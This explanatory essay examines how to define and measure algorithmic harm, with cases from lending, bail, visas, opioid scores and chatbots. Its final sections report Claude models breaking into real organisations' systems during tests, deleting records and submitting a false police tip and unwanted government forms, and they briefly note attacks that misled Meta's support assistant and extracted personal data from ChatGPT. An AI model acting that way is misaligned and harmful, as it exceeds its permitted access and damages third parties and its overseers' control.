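These definitions cover which harms to count but not what makes something a harm. According to *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024), most writers on algorithmic harm don't explain this either. The few who do usually borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a setback to an interest, meaning something a person has a stake in.

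A setback has to be measured against a baseline. The counterfactual account compares what happened with what would otherwise have happened, as in OQ's case. It works for many cases, including most loan refusals, but its two best-known difficulties both matter for AI.

One problem for the counterfactual account is pre-emption, where a backup cause was ready to produce the same result. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the heart attack didn't harm him, which is hard to believe.

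Suppose a lender's software first rejects anyone with a low credit score, then uses a second filter to reject anyone who has moved house in the past year. An applicant who recently moved has a low score because of an error in her file, so the software rejects her at the first step. Without the error, the second filter would have rejected her. On the counterfactual account, the faulty score did her no harm, and it would not count as an AI harm under CSET's test, because she would have been refused the loan anyway. A company could therefore make a bad model look harmless by adding a redundant filter after it.

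The other difficulty is that the counterfactual account counts failing to benefit someone as harming them. For example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman has harmed him. It also implies that everyone who doesn't give me a present harms me.

Beckers and colleagues' definition deals with both. It starts from a default, a level of wellbeing against which to judge the outcome. An action harms someone if

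1. she ends up below the default, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition relies on a definition of causation Halpern developed earlier. To test whether an action caused an outcome, we imagine the alternative action, but we may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were. In the bank example, the second filter did not reject the applicant, because her file never reached it. If we hold that fixed and imagine an accurate score, she gets the loan, so the faulty score caused the refusal. If we also take having the loan as the default, the score harmed her. By the same reasoning, Batman's heart attack was harmful, because we can hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him.

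Under the first condition, Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs. Robin had no particular reason to expect them, so the default is not having them, and he is no worse off than that. If Batman were a professional golfer who had bought his caddie Robin a new set every season, the default would be getting the clubs, and keeping them would harm Robin. Beckers and colleagues think tipping works the same way. A waiter in the United States depends on tips and nearly always gets one, so a customer who leaves nothing harms him, but in European countries where nobody expects a tip, the same customer merely fails to benefit him.

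A loan refusal could be a harm or only a failure to benefit, depending on the default. If the default is having no loan, Lender A only failed to benefit the applicant who scored 0.75, but if the default is the credit that someone with her record can normally get, A harmed her. A bank that cancels an overdraft has a much weaker case for saying it merely failed to benefit the customer if she has relied on that overdraft for ten years.

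One could object that the verdict now depends mostly on the default, since people who disagree about whether something is a harm can simply choose different defaults. Beckers and colleagues accept this and regard it as an advantage. They imagine a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares his death with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, so the comparison should be with what could have happened under that policy. The definition doesn't determine which default is right, and Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing one. It does show that the two sides could agree about every medical fact and still disagree about harm because they use different defaults.

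It matters that the default is a level of wellbeing rather than a standard action. Richens, Beard and Thompson proposed a definition that compares what someone did with a default action, such as following clinical guidelines. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor can follow the guidelines and prescribe a drug that gives the patient a rare and severe allergic reaction. The doctor took the default action, so under that definition there was no harm, although the patient is clearly worse off. The same objection applies to AI. If the default were "use the system as the manual instructs", a deployer who followed the manual could never be said to harm anyone.

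Their example of a self-driving car shows how the result depends on the alternatives we consider. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead and will hit it within eight seconds unless it changes course. The driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him slightly. Hitting the other vehicle would have injured him much more seriously. Let Bob's wellbeing be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle, and let the default be 1.

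If the manufacturer gave the car only two options, to steer into the fence or do nothing, the car harmed Bob. He is below the default, and if we hold fixed that the car did not hit the other vehicle, he would have been unhurt had it not steered into the fence. But doing nothing would actually have left him worse off, at 0. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a stricter notion, by which an action strictly harms someone only if it harms them and the alternative would not actually have been worse for them. By that test the car did not strictly harm Bob, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

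Bob says the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If he could have, and we add an alert as a third option, the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer left that option out of the car's design. An investigator who considers only the options built into a system will therefore tend to underestimate the harm it caused.

### Harming and wronging

A person can be harmed without anyone treating her badly. For Feinberg, wronging someone means treating her unjustly, in a morally indefensible way, whereas "harm" carries no such judgment. If you injure someone who attacked you without provocation, you have harmed him but probably not wronged him. An earthquake can harm people without wronging them, but a builder who ignored the safety code can do both.

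Diberardino and colleagues argue that research on AI mostly fails to distinguish harming people from wronging them, because the harms that get attention tend to be unjust. In one of their examples, a company's automated system selects an employee for redundancy on justifiable grounds. Losing the job may harm him badly, but the company hasn't wronged him. A system that calculates the best dose of radiation for a cancer patient may likewise lead to physical damage that nobody could reasonably object to.

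The difference between a harm and a wrong matters because a person who has been wronged usually has a claim against somebody, while a person who has only been harmed may not. Diberardino and colleagues worry that researchers understate what companies owe by talking only about harm. They also say that harms that wrong nobody still require remedies, but they don't fully explain who would owe those remedies.

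A person can also be wronged without being harmed. Suppose a lender throws away applications from one ethnic group unread, and one of the applicants gets a cheaper loan elsewhere. The lender has wronged her, even though she is better off than if it had treated her properly. A register of harms would probably leave out her case.

Some philosophers go further and hold that a belief can wrong a person even if nobody acts on it. They call this doxastic wronging. For example, a guest at a club might assume that a black member is a waiter but never say so. If the member found out, he would have reason to feel insulted, and it seems he would resent the belief itself. Sceptics reply that beliefs should follow the evidence and that we can't choose them as we choose actions. In their view, the member's real complaint is about the guest's careless thinking, or about how the guest might treat him later.

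This argument doesn't obviously extend to scores. If a bank stores a score of 0.60 for someone and no employee ever looks at it, it is hard to say who holds the belief. Lazar and Stone's related position is easier to apply, because it concerns how well a model performs for different groups rather than what anybody thinks. But if a score can wrong someone in the way a belief might, SCHUFA could have wronged OQ just by scoring her, before any lender asked for the score. The central claim would still hold, because it is about harm, but a developer could no longer use that claim to conclude that it had done nothing wrong.

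### What equal approval rates hide

Lender B approves everyone, so its approval rates are perfectly equal. To find out what this does to borrowers we need to know how a loan changes their lives, and the approval rates don't tell us. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, used changes in credit scores as the indicator. They assumed that a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150, on a scale from 300 to 850, and that being refused changes nothing. If p is the probability of repayment, the expected change for someone who gets a loan is

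75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

The expected change is zero when p is 2/3, or about 0.67. Below that, a borrower can expect to lose points. At 0.60, the expected change is 135 − 150, or −15.

| Probability of repayment | Expected change in credit score | Older applicants | Younger applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −15 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.75 | +18.75 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.85 | +41.25 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.95 | +63.75 | 40 | 10 |

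B's equal rates therefore don't show that 10 older and 30 younger borrowers can expect to end up with a lower credit score than if B had refused them. B still wants to lend to them because its threshold of about 0.57 is below the borrowers' break-even point. A loan to anyone between those two points benefits the bank but, on average, hurts the borrower's credit score.

Comparing the lenders' policies shows that the approval rates give little information. The averages below cover all 100 applicants in each group, with refused applicants counted as having no change.

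| Policy | Older approved | Younger approved | Ratio of approval rates | Average change, older | Average change, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 70 | 30 | 0.43 | +37.9 | +14.6 |
| Lender A, with a lower threshold for younger applicants | 70 | 70 | 1.00 | +37.9 | +22.1 |
| Lender B | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | +40.1 | +17.6 |
| Lender B, with the higher threshold | 90 | 70 | 0.78 | +41.6 | +22.1 |

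When B raised its threshold, its ratio fell from 1 to 0.78, which would have counted against it under the four-fifths rule. Yet both groups' scores do better under the new policy, because B no longer lends to the people at 0.60. Equal approval rates don't in themselves cause the harm. A also approves both groups at equal rates, and its policy raises younger applicants' scores by as much as B's stricter policy does, because A doesn't lend to anyone below 0.75.

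Liu and colleagues say that a policy does "active harm" to a group if it lowers the group's average score, and "relative harm" if the average ends up lower than it would under the policy that maximises the bank's profit. By the first standard, B harms neither group, since both averages rise, but these averages also hide the 30 younger borrowers at 0.60. In the model, refusal is harmless in itself. If a bank turns away people who would have repaid, the loss appears as a widening gap between the groups, although Liu and colleagues note that one could change the model to count the harm of refusal directly.

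They prove that a bank that simply maximises profit never does active harm if it is pickier than the borrowers' interests require. With their figures, a default must cost the bank more than twice what it earns from a repaid loan. That seems reasonable for ordinary lending, where the bank risks the whole loan to earn some interest. The result applies to Lender A, which loses 40 on a default and earns 10 on a repaid loan, but not to Lender B, which loses 40 and earns 30. B's customers still gain on average, but a lender with high interest rates and weaker applicants could make money from a group whose scores were falling.

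Liu and colleagues also ran simulations using about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan, requiring it to approve black and white applicants at equal rates lowered the black group's average score. Maximising profit did not lower it, and neither did a rule that gave black and white applicants who would repay the same chance of a loan. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the policies did active harm. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the score changes of 75 and 150 points were assumptions, and different values would move the break-even point. Liu and colleagues add that if a bank underestimates how reliably a disadvantaged group repays, fairness rules are more likely to help that group.

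Their model also stops after one round of lending. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) follows groups over many rounds, again with data on credit scores and race. In its simulations, equal approval rates temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left everyone better off. This does not refute the one-round result, since the outcome depends on the task and the starting conditions. But a policy can be harmful after two years and beneficial after twenty, so anyone who calls it one or the other should say when they are measuring its effects.

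A credit score is itself only an indirect measure of how a loan affects the borrower. A woman who borrows to repair her car, keeps her job because of it and later misses her payments will lose 150 points, but she may still be glad she took the loan. Liu and colleagues' calculation reflects what happens to borrowers better than approval rates do, but still imperfectly.

### Questions for classifying an effect

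Telling an impact from a harm starts with identifying who or what bears the effect, as narrowly as the data allow. Younger applicants gained from Lender B's policy on average, but those with a score of 0.60 could expect to lose. CSET's framework counts harm to companies, places and products as well as people, so an assessment should specify which of these is affected.

The next step is to state what the outcome is being compared with. For a borrower who defaulted, the comparison might be her score before the loan or what would have happened if B had refused her. For the applicant whom A turned away, it might be having no loan or having the credit that similar people get. If something else would have produced the same result anyway, the comparison needs checking, because it may make the actual cause seem irrelevant. People who disagree about whether there was any harm are often using different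 comparisons.

Severity and reversibility are separate. A 150-point fall in a credit score is serious for someone about to apply for a mortgage and may hardly matter to someone who owns her home, though both can rebuild their scores in time. A child wrongly placed in foster care can't get those years back. The Canadian government's questionnaire for automated decision systems, which Metcalf and colleagues describe, includes questions about whether the stakes are very high and whether the impacts are reversible. Canadian critics called its scored yes/no format shallow because it doesn't require anyone to explain how the system works. A short description of what the person lost and what it would take to restore it is more useful than a yes/no answer.

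The last question is whether the harm has happened or only might. When B lends to 30 younger people who each have a 0.60 chance of repaying, all of them face a potential harm. The expected loss is 15 points each, but about 18 will repay and gain 75 points, and about 12 will default and lose 150. Before the loans fall due, B can still reduce the risk for all 30, for instance by offering smaller loans. Afterwards, about 12 people will have lower scores, and they may need different things from B than the other 18 do.

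## Measuring how far decision-makers rely on the output

Lender A used a fixed cut-off to refuse the applicant who scored 0.75, so we can easily see how the score led to the refusal. If a loan officer had read the score and signed the refusal herself, we would find it harder to tell how much the score mattered, because she might have refused the same applicant without it. To measure reliance, we need to compare the decisions people make with an output to the ones they would make without it.

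How often decision-makers agree with a tool can greatly overstate how far they rely on it, because they might have made the same decisions without it. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw the recommendation of the PSA, the pretrial tool that Utah also uses, in some cases but not in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for 1,891 cases. The judges' choice between cash bail and release without a deposit matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it and 69.9% of the time when they didn't, a difference of only 5.6 percentage points.

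### From advice to automatic action

A deployer can treat an output as one piece of evidence among several, as a default that staff need a reason to depart from, or as an instruction that software carries out. A human "in the loop" makes each decision with the system's help, while a human "on the loop" watches the system act and can step in. Hoffmann warns that people are poor at watching a machine passively for long periods. US road safety investigators found many crashes in which a car's autopilot handed control to the driver less than a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge but with no time to do anything useful.

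Some deployers describe an output as advice and then treat it as binding. STAT reporters Ross and Herman examined the algorithms used in coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public health insurance for older people. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy told them that firms called the algorithm suggestive but it ended up as "a hard-and-fast rule".

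Arkansas pays for home care for people with disabilities. Nurses used to set the number of hours, but in 2016 the state began using an algorithm to do it for about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018). An assessor still met each person, asked about their health and entered the answers, but had little say in the number of hours the software calculated. Many people lost a large part of their care although their health had not changed.

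A lawsuit by Legal Aid of Arkansas revealed that the software mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reports that this reduced the hours of hundreds of people, and Hoffmann reports that it led to incorrect calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Brant Fries, who developed the family of assessment tools behind the algorithm, denied that leaving out diabetes was an error. Neither the state agency nor the software vendor had noticed the problem before the case went to court.

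In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the algorithm because the state had not given the public adequate notice. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that when the state asked whether it could award hours without the algorithm, a federal official replied that it could not let nurses use their discretion. On that view, an assessor who thought someone's hours were far too low could not raise them, so training her to be more sceptical of the software would not have helped.

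### Why people accept wrong outputs

People who can override an output often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Anchoring is the tendency to start from a given number and adjust it too little. A nurse who would have given someone 50 hours of care a week might see a computed figure of 32 and settle on 36. A log would record this as an override, even though the software's figure moved her decision most of the way from 50 to 32.

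Hoffmann suspects both biases in a British case. Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit, ran TOEIC, a test that visa applicants could use to prove their English. In February 2014 a BBC documentary showed stand-ins taking the speaking test. ETS then used voice recognition software to look for the same voice on several people's tests. Hoffmann writes that the software flagged 97% of the recordings and that reviewers then declared more than half of these tests invalid.

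The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives a different sequence of events. The software flagged 58,464 tests, or 88% of all those taken worldwide. Two trained listeners then independently checked each match, confirming 58% and leaving some doubt about the other 42%. After that, ETS looked at the pattern of results at each test centre and classed 58% of UK tests as invalid and 39% as questionable. The combined figure of 97% was therefore produced after the human checks.

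The listeners rejected 42% of matches, so they were not simply approving whatever the software gave them. But that rate doesn't show whether they were right about the matches they accepted, and ETS had run no pilot or control group for this test. Two experts estimated error rates without knowing how accurate the listeners were. One, for the National Union of Students, thought the software could be wrong in up to 20% of cases and human listeners in up to 30%. The other, for the Home Office, the ministry in charge of visas, put the share of people wrongly identified at well below 1%, partly because the listeners had rejected so many matches.

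ETS started with 19 experienced staff to listen to flagged tests and brought in about 70 more. If they shared the work equally and every flagged test was checked twice, each person did about 1,300 checks. A listener's doubts about a flagged test rarely cleared the person who took it. ETS accepted only 2,222 UK tests as valid and classed 22,476 as questionable, and people with a questionable result had to take another test if they wanted to extend their visas.

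The Home Office is a better example of over-reliance than the listeners. For two years it revoked the visas of people with invalid results without asking an expert whether the method worked. The five officials it sent to see how ETS did the checks had no expertise in voice recognition. It also did not investigate oddities in the results. For instance, 100 people with invalid speaking tests had scored too low to study in the UK, which is strange if they had paid a fluent speaker to take the test. The National Audit Office still thought widespread cheating was likely, because the marks were so unusual. Many of the accusations may have been correct, but the Home Office had no good way of knowing which.

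People may also follow an output they doubt, because departing from it is risky for them. NarxCare software gives American doctors scores for a patient's risk of misusing opioids or dying of an overdose. Its maker insists that a score does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But Wired's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) explains that most states require doctors to check the state's prescription database before prescribing certain drugs, and that police in some states can search the database too.

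Wired reports that hospital staff stopped giving opioids to Kathryn, a 32-year-old with endometriosis, on her fourth day there, and one of them mentioned the high scores in her chart. Her gynaecologist then dropped her as a patient, citing a NarxCare report. Kathryn eventually suspected that her two sick dogs had raised her scores, because vets' prescriptions for opioids and sedatives go under the owner's name. The company behind NarxCare says pets very rarely raise a score. A doctor could probably have cleared this up by asking her.

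A doctor may be prosecuted or lose her licence if she ignores a high opioid risk score and the patient overdoses, but she risks much less if she follows the score and leaves a patient in pain. In *Dosing Discrimination*, the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva argues that the scores coerce clinicians into cutting patients' doses, since law enforcement agencies search the same data for doctors who seem to prescribe too much. *Vigilant Algorithms and the Contagion of Risk in Automated Opioid Risk Assessment* (2026), based on interviews with clinicians and observation in clinics, found that doctors' careers had become tied to their patients' scores. Some clinicians refused to use the scores or found ways to limit their influence, but they couldn't avoid them completely.

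It is unclear how much NarxCare itself has changed prescribing. Hoffmann links it to an overall fall in prescriptions, but Wired notes that the amount of opioids prescribed fell by 60% between 2011 and 2020, when doctors were under many other pressures to prescribe less. It is also unclear whether patients would be better off if doctors ignored the scores. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* pointed out in 2023 that nobody had clinically evaluated NarxCare's overdose score.

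### What judges do with risk scores

Lenient recommendations can also make decision-makers more lenient. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where courts were already using risk predictions when the state introduced recommendations on how to act on them. Because judges received recommendations in only some cases, Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%, likely because a judge who follows a recommendation takes less blame if the defendant reoffends.

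Suppose a judge loses 10 points of reputation when someone she releases reoffends, and she releases people as long as her expected loss is at most 2 points. She will release anyone with up to a 20% chance of reoffending. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, so that she loses only 5 points, she will release anyone with up to a 40% chance, even though she has learned nothing new about the defendant.

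This effect may be limited to borderline cases. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations, but it rose by only four points, from 63% to 67%. Judges may also use their discretion unevenly. Albright found that they departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk.

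In the Utah trial by Imai and colleagues, judges set cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7% of the cases where they had not seen it and 46.1% of those where they had. Both figures are shares of all cases, including those where the PSA didn't recommend release. Among the cases where it did, judges set cash bail about 80% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 72% after seeing it. On balance, the PSA changed about eight of every hundred such decisions, though someone who knew only the 72% figure might think that Utah's judges ignore it.

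These figures still don't tell us whether judges decide better with a score. That is hard to find out, because if a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this by using the random assignment. Take an invented trial with 1,000 defendants in each group:

| | Released, then reoffended | Released, did not reoffend |
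|---|---|---|
| Judges with the score | 100 | 600 |
| Judges without the score | 90 | 560 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would not reoffend if released. We don't know N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. A judge errs by releasing someone who reoffends or by imposing bail on someone who would not have reoffended. Judges make 100 + (N − 600) errors with the score and 90 + (N − 560) without it, so they make 30 fewer errors with the score, whatever N is.

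In the real trial, seeing the PSA made no difference to the judges' error rate. The PSA alone tended to do worse than the judges, mostly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions, but some signs that judges who saw the PSA became more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky.

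Reliance can also change over time. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to risk scores in sentencing but systematically departed from the recommendations. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. An earlier version of the paper reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time, so a deployer that measures reliance only in the first few months may overestimate it.

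Judges should not ignore algorithms. Dyevre describes research in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of crime at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the risk range instead of concentrating on the riskiest. If human decisions are this inconsistent, an override may well replace a good output with a worse decision.

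Most of this evidence is about scores, and people may treat advice from a language model differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model in place of the judge, and it made worse decisions, but this measured the model's accuracy rather than how a judge would use its advice. Reliance on a language model is also harder to measure, because the model can give fluent reasons for its answer and a reader may accept some and reject others. Hoffmann cites research in which explanations sometimes made overreliance worse. In other research, people who knew little about AI relied on it more, while those who knew more tended to distrust it too much and made less accurate decisions as a result.

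### How errors and acceptance combine

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewers accept 80% of the wrong outputs, and appeals reverse 25% of the resulting decisions. Then 500 outputs are wrong, 400 of them become decisions, and 300 of those decisions are never corrected. In general,

uncorrected wrong decisions = cases × error rate × acceptance rate × (1 − reversal rate).

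The acceptance rate here covers wrong outputs only.

| Change | Wrong outputs | Accepted | Reversed on appeal | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| Error rate falls to 2.5% | 250 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Acceptance rate falls to 40% | 500 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Error rate falls to 2.5%, acceptance rises to 95% | 250 | 237.5 | 59.4 | 178.1 |

Halving the error rate prevents as many wrong decisions as halving the rate at which people accept wrong outputs. But people may check a system less carefully once it becomes more accurate. If the error rate is halved but acceptance of wrong outputs rises to 95%, about 178 wrong decisions remain instead of 150.

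With more sceptical reviewers, a more accurate system could increase the number of wrong decisions that go uncorrected. If the reviewers accept only 40% of wrong outputs at first, 150 wrong decisions go uncorrected. If the developer then halves the error rate and the reviewers relax until they accept 95% of wrong outputs, the number rises to 178.

The formula leaves out the damage reviewers do when they override correct outputs. Suppose reviewers reject 1% of the example's 9,500 correct outputs, then 5% after a manager tells them to be more critical. Accepted errors fall from 400 to 200, but mistaken overrides rise from 95 to 475. If each mistaken override produces a wrong decision, the total number of wrong decisions before appeals rises from 495 to 675. Reviewers therefore have to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, not just reject more outputs.

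A reversal rate of 25% may also be optimistic. Reaching it would take, for example, half of the people with wrong decisions appealing and half of those winning. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer in the Arkansas case, at one point counted nine successes among 196 people who had appealed. At that success rate, even if all 400 people with wrong decisions in the example appealed, only about 18 would have their decisions corrected.

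### What to record

The acceptance rate for wrong outputs is the hardest number to get, because a deployer doesn't normally know which outputs are wrong. A deployer can measure it by mixing in cases with known answers. ETS could have tested its listeners on pairs of recordings, some from the same speaker and some from different ones, before anyone lost a visa. A deployer can also ask reviewers to write down their own decision before they see the output, and record how often they change it. Where acceptable, it can hide the output in a random sample of cases to get the sort of comparison that the Utah and Dane County trials had.

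Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A rate of 1% could mean the system is excellent or nobody is checking. It helps to break the rate down by reviewer, by the affected person's group, and by whether the override helped or hurt that person. An average would have hidden the difference Albright found between Black and white defendants.

Override accuracy is the share of overrides that turn out to be right. When an officer approves someone the system would have refused, the lender can check whether the loan is repaid. When the officer refuses someone the system would have approved, there is no loan to check, so the lender needs a second reviewer or a randomised comparison.

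Time per case can reveal reviews too short to be real. If a file takes five minutes to read and the typical reviewer approves the output after 20 seconds, she isn't reading the file. A longer time is less conclusive, because she may have spent it looking for reasons to agree.

A deployer should record how many people appeal, how many win and why. People with invalid or questionable TOEIC results won about 40% of the first-level appeals that went to a hearing. Many appeals were decided on human rights grounds, such as the right to family life, so this doesn't show that 40% of the accusations were false. The Home Office analysed the reasons for its first 385 defeats. In 17% of them the person had proved their innocence, and in 57% the cheating had not been proved. The Home Office didn't analyse later defeats, so it can't readily say how many of the thousands of people who won had been falsely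 accused.

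## Harms that need no decision by a deployer

Some AI outputs cause harm without any decision by a deployer, either because the output hurts someone as soon as it appears or because the person who acts on it isn't a deployer. These cases conflict with the central claim, which implies that a deployer could always have prevented the harm by deciding otherwise. The Home Office had that chance, because it could have questioned ETS's results before it cancelled anyone's visa.

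### A chatbot's words

In November 2024 a 29-year-old graduate student was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. The conversation began normally, but then Gemini called him a burden on society and asked him to die. He told CBS News that the message had scared him for more than a day. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) records this as psychological harm to an individual, with Google as the provider and no deployer, since the student was using Gemini for himself.

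Reading the message upset him, even though nobody used it to decide anything about him. The harm was fairly mild, but it is enough to refute the central claim. It counts as harm on both accounts discussed earlier, because he would have been better off without the message, and someone who asks for help with homework can normally expect not to be threatened.

The case of a user who acts on a chatbot's answer fits the central claim a little better. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together, gets a wrong answer and falls ill. She relied on the output and made a decision, but under the AI Act she isn't a deployer, because her use was personal. The claim would cover her case if it required only that somebody rely on the output, but that person would be the victim. When Allmendinger and colleagues record who stood between a system's act and the people it hurt, their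 coding rules never count the injured person.

Search results and recommendations raise the same problem on a larger scale. Hoffmann describes an audit which found that Amazon searches for popular vaccine terms ranked products containing misinformation above accurate ones. Amazon is a deployer because it runs the ranking, but it made no decision about any particular reader, and each reader chose what to believe.

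### Content about other people

AI can also harm people who have never used it. Suppose a chatbot's answer states, falsely, that a teacher has a conviction for theft, and the father who asked passes this on to other parents. If a school had asked the chatbot about her and then turned her down for a job, the school would be a deployer and the central claim would hold. But her reputation among the parents suffers whether or not any school asks. (Such disputes have reached the courts, as in a German case about AI search summaries.)

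Degrading content can hurt people even when nobody believes it. Hoffmann reports that antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels "Jewish baby stroller". Google's image search matches the words in a query to the words near a picture. Because no such product exists, there were no other results for the phrase, and anyone who searched for it saw the ovens first. The search algorithm worked as Google had designed it, and no organisation used the results to decide how to treat anyone.

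Someone does decide to make a sexual deepfake. "Nudify" apps let users create fake intimate images of real people without their consent. Hoffmann found dozens of such incidents in the AI Incident Database, and the victims were overwhelmingly women and girls. A man who makes and shares such a picture of a classmate mistreats her by doing so. He doesn't use the picture to decide how to treat her, as a lender uses a score to decide how to treat an applicant.

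Whether someone who misuses AI counts as a deployer may depend on whether he makes money from it. Allmendinger and colleagues treat a lone person who makes a revenge deepfake as a private user, but someone who sells the images or runs a scam for money can be a deployer. The victim may suffer equally either way. For the seller, one could say that the central claim is technically true, but it doesn't help prevent the harm, because a deployer who wants the harm won't use his chance to stop it.

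Some malicious uses do fit the claim. In April 2026 hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, then took over the accounts. Meta was using the assistant to automate account recovery, so it relied on the outputs much as a bank with an automatic cut-off does. Meta could have required another check before an account was linked to a new address.

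### Harm before anyone sees an output

A developer may copy someone's posts or photographs into its training data without asking her. If she has an interest in controlling that information, the copying harms that interest before the model exists. Some might say the developer has wronged her but doesn't harm her until the information gets out.

Copying the data counts against the broader view, which people may take from the central claim, that AI does no harm until somebody deploys it. It isn't strictly a counterexample to the claim itself, which is about outputs. Training also uses electricity, even if nobody ever uses the model. Hoffmann lists energy consumption among the harms that rarely happen as separate events, so incident registers can't easily capture them.

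Training data can also reappear in an output. Hoffmann describes an investigation which found that an attack could make ChatGPT reveal personal details from its training data, including phone numbers and home addresses. If a stalker obtained a woman's address this way, she would be in danger even though no organisation had made a decision about her. The investigation is evidence of potential harm because it showed that this could happen, not that it had happened to anyone.

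### Systems that act

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or filling in forms. Its output can have effects before anyone reads it. Warehouse machines have done this for years. In December 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon was the deployer, but nobody had used the machine's output to decide how to treat those workers.

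Some incidents in 2026 involved no separate deployer. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests, and it later found a fourth incident. The test instructions stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the models were connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

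The runs were tests of what the models could do, which Anthropic regularly conducts before releasing a model. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the model took one action after another without a person intervening. In one incident, a model downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records. Anthropic was not using the tests to make a decision about the companies the models broke into, and those companies had not chosen to use the models for anything.

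Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

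The false tip to the police is a weaker example. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The submission was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October. In CSET's terms, this was at most a harm issue, not a harm event.

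But if a detective had followed up the tip and questioned an innocent man, the police would have relied on an AI output without knowing it. They had not chosen to use an AI system, so it would be odd to call them its deployer. The same Anthropic report described a model that should have stopped before submitting forms to a government website but submitted them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

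### How common these harms are

How much these cases matter for prevention depends on how many there are. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms of harm by studying more than 200 incidents in depth. The last column of the table below applies the central claim to each mechanism.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example | Does a deployer's decision come in between? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | A "nudify" app | Sometimes |
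| Misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions | Phishing with ChatGPT | Rarely |
| Attack | Someone manipulates or breaks into the system | The Instagram takeovers | Sometimes |
| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or is biased | COMPAS, or a chatbot's threats | Often, but not always |
| Failure of human oversight | People fail to catch or overrule a bad output | The cancelled visas | Usually |
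| Integration harm | A working system does damage in the setting where someone uses it | Starbucks' shift scheduling | Usually |

The Starbucks software assigned shifts based on predicted store traffic, so workers' hours kept changing, often at short notice. Nothing had malfunctioned, and Hoffmann thinks Starbucks probably didn't mean to cause hardship. The company could have kept the predictions and given its staff steadier hours, so this harm fits the central claim well.

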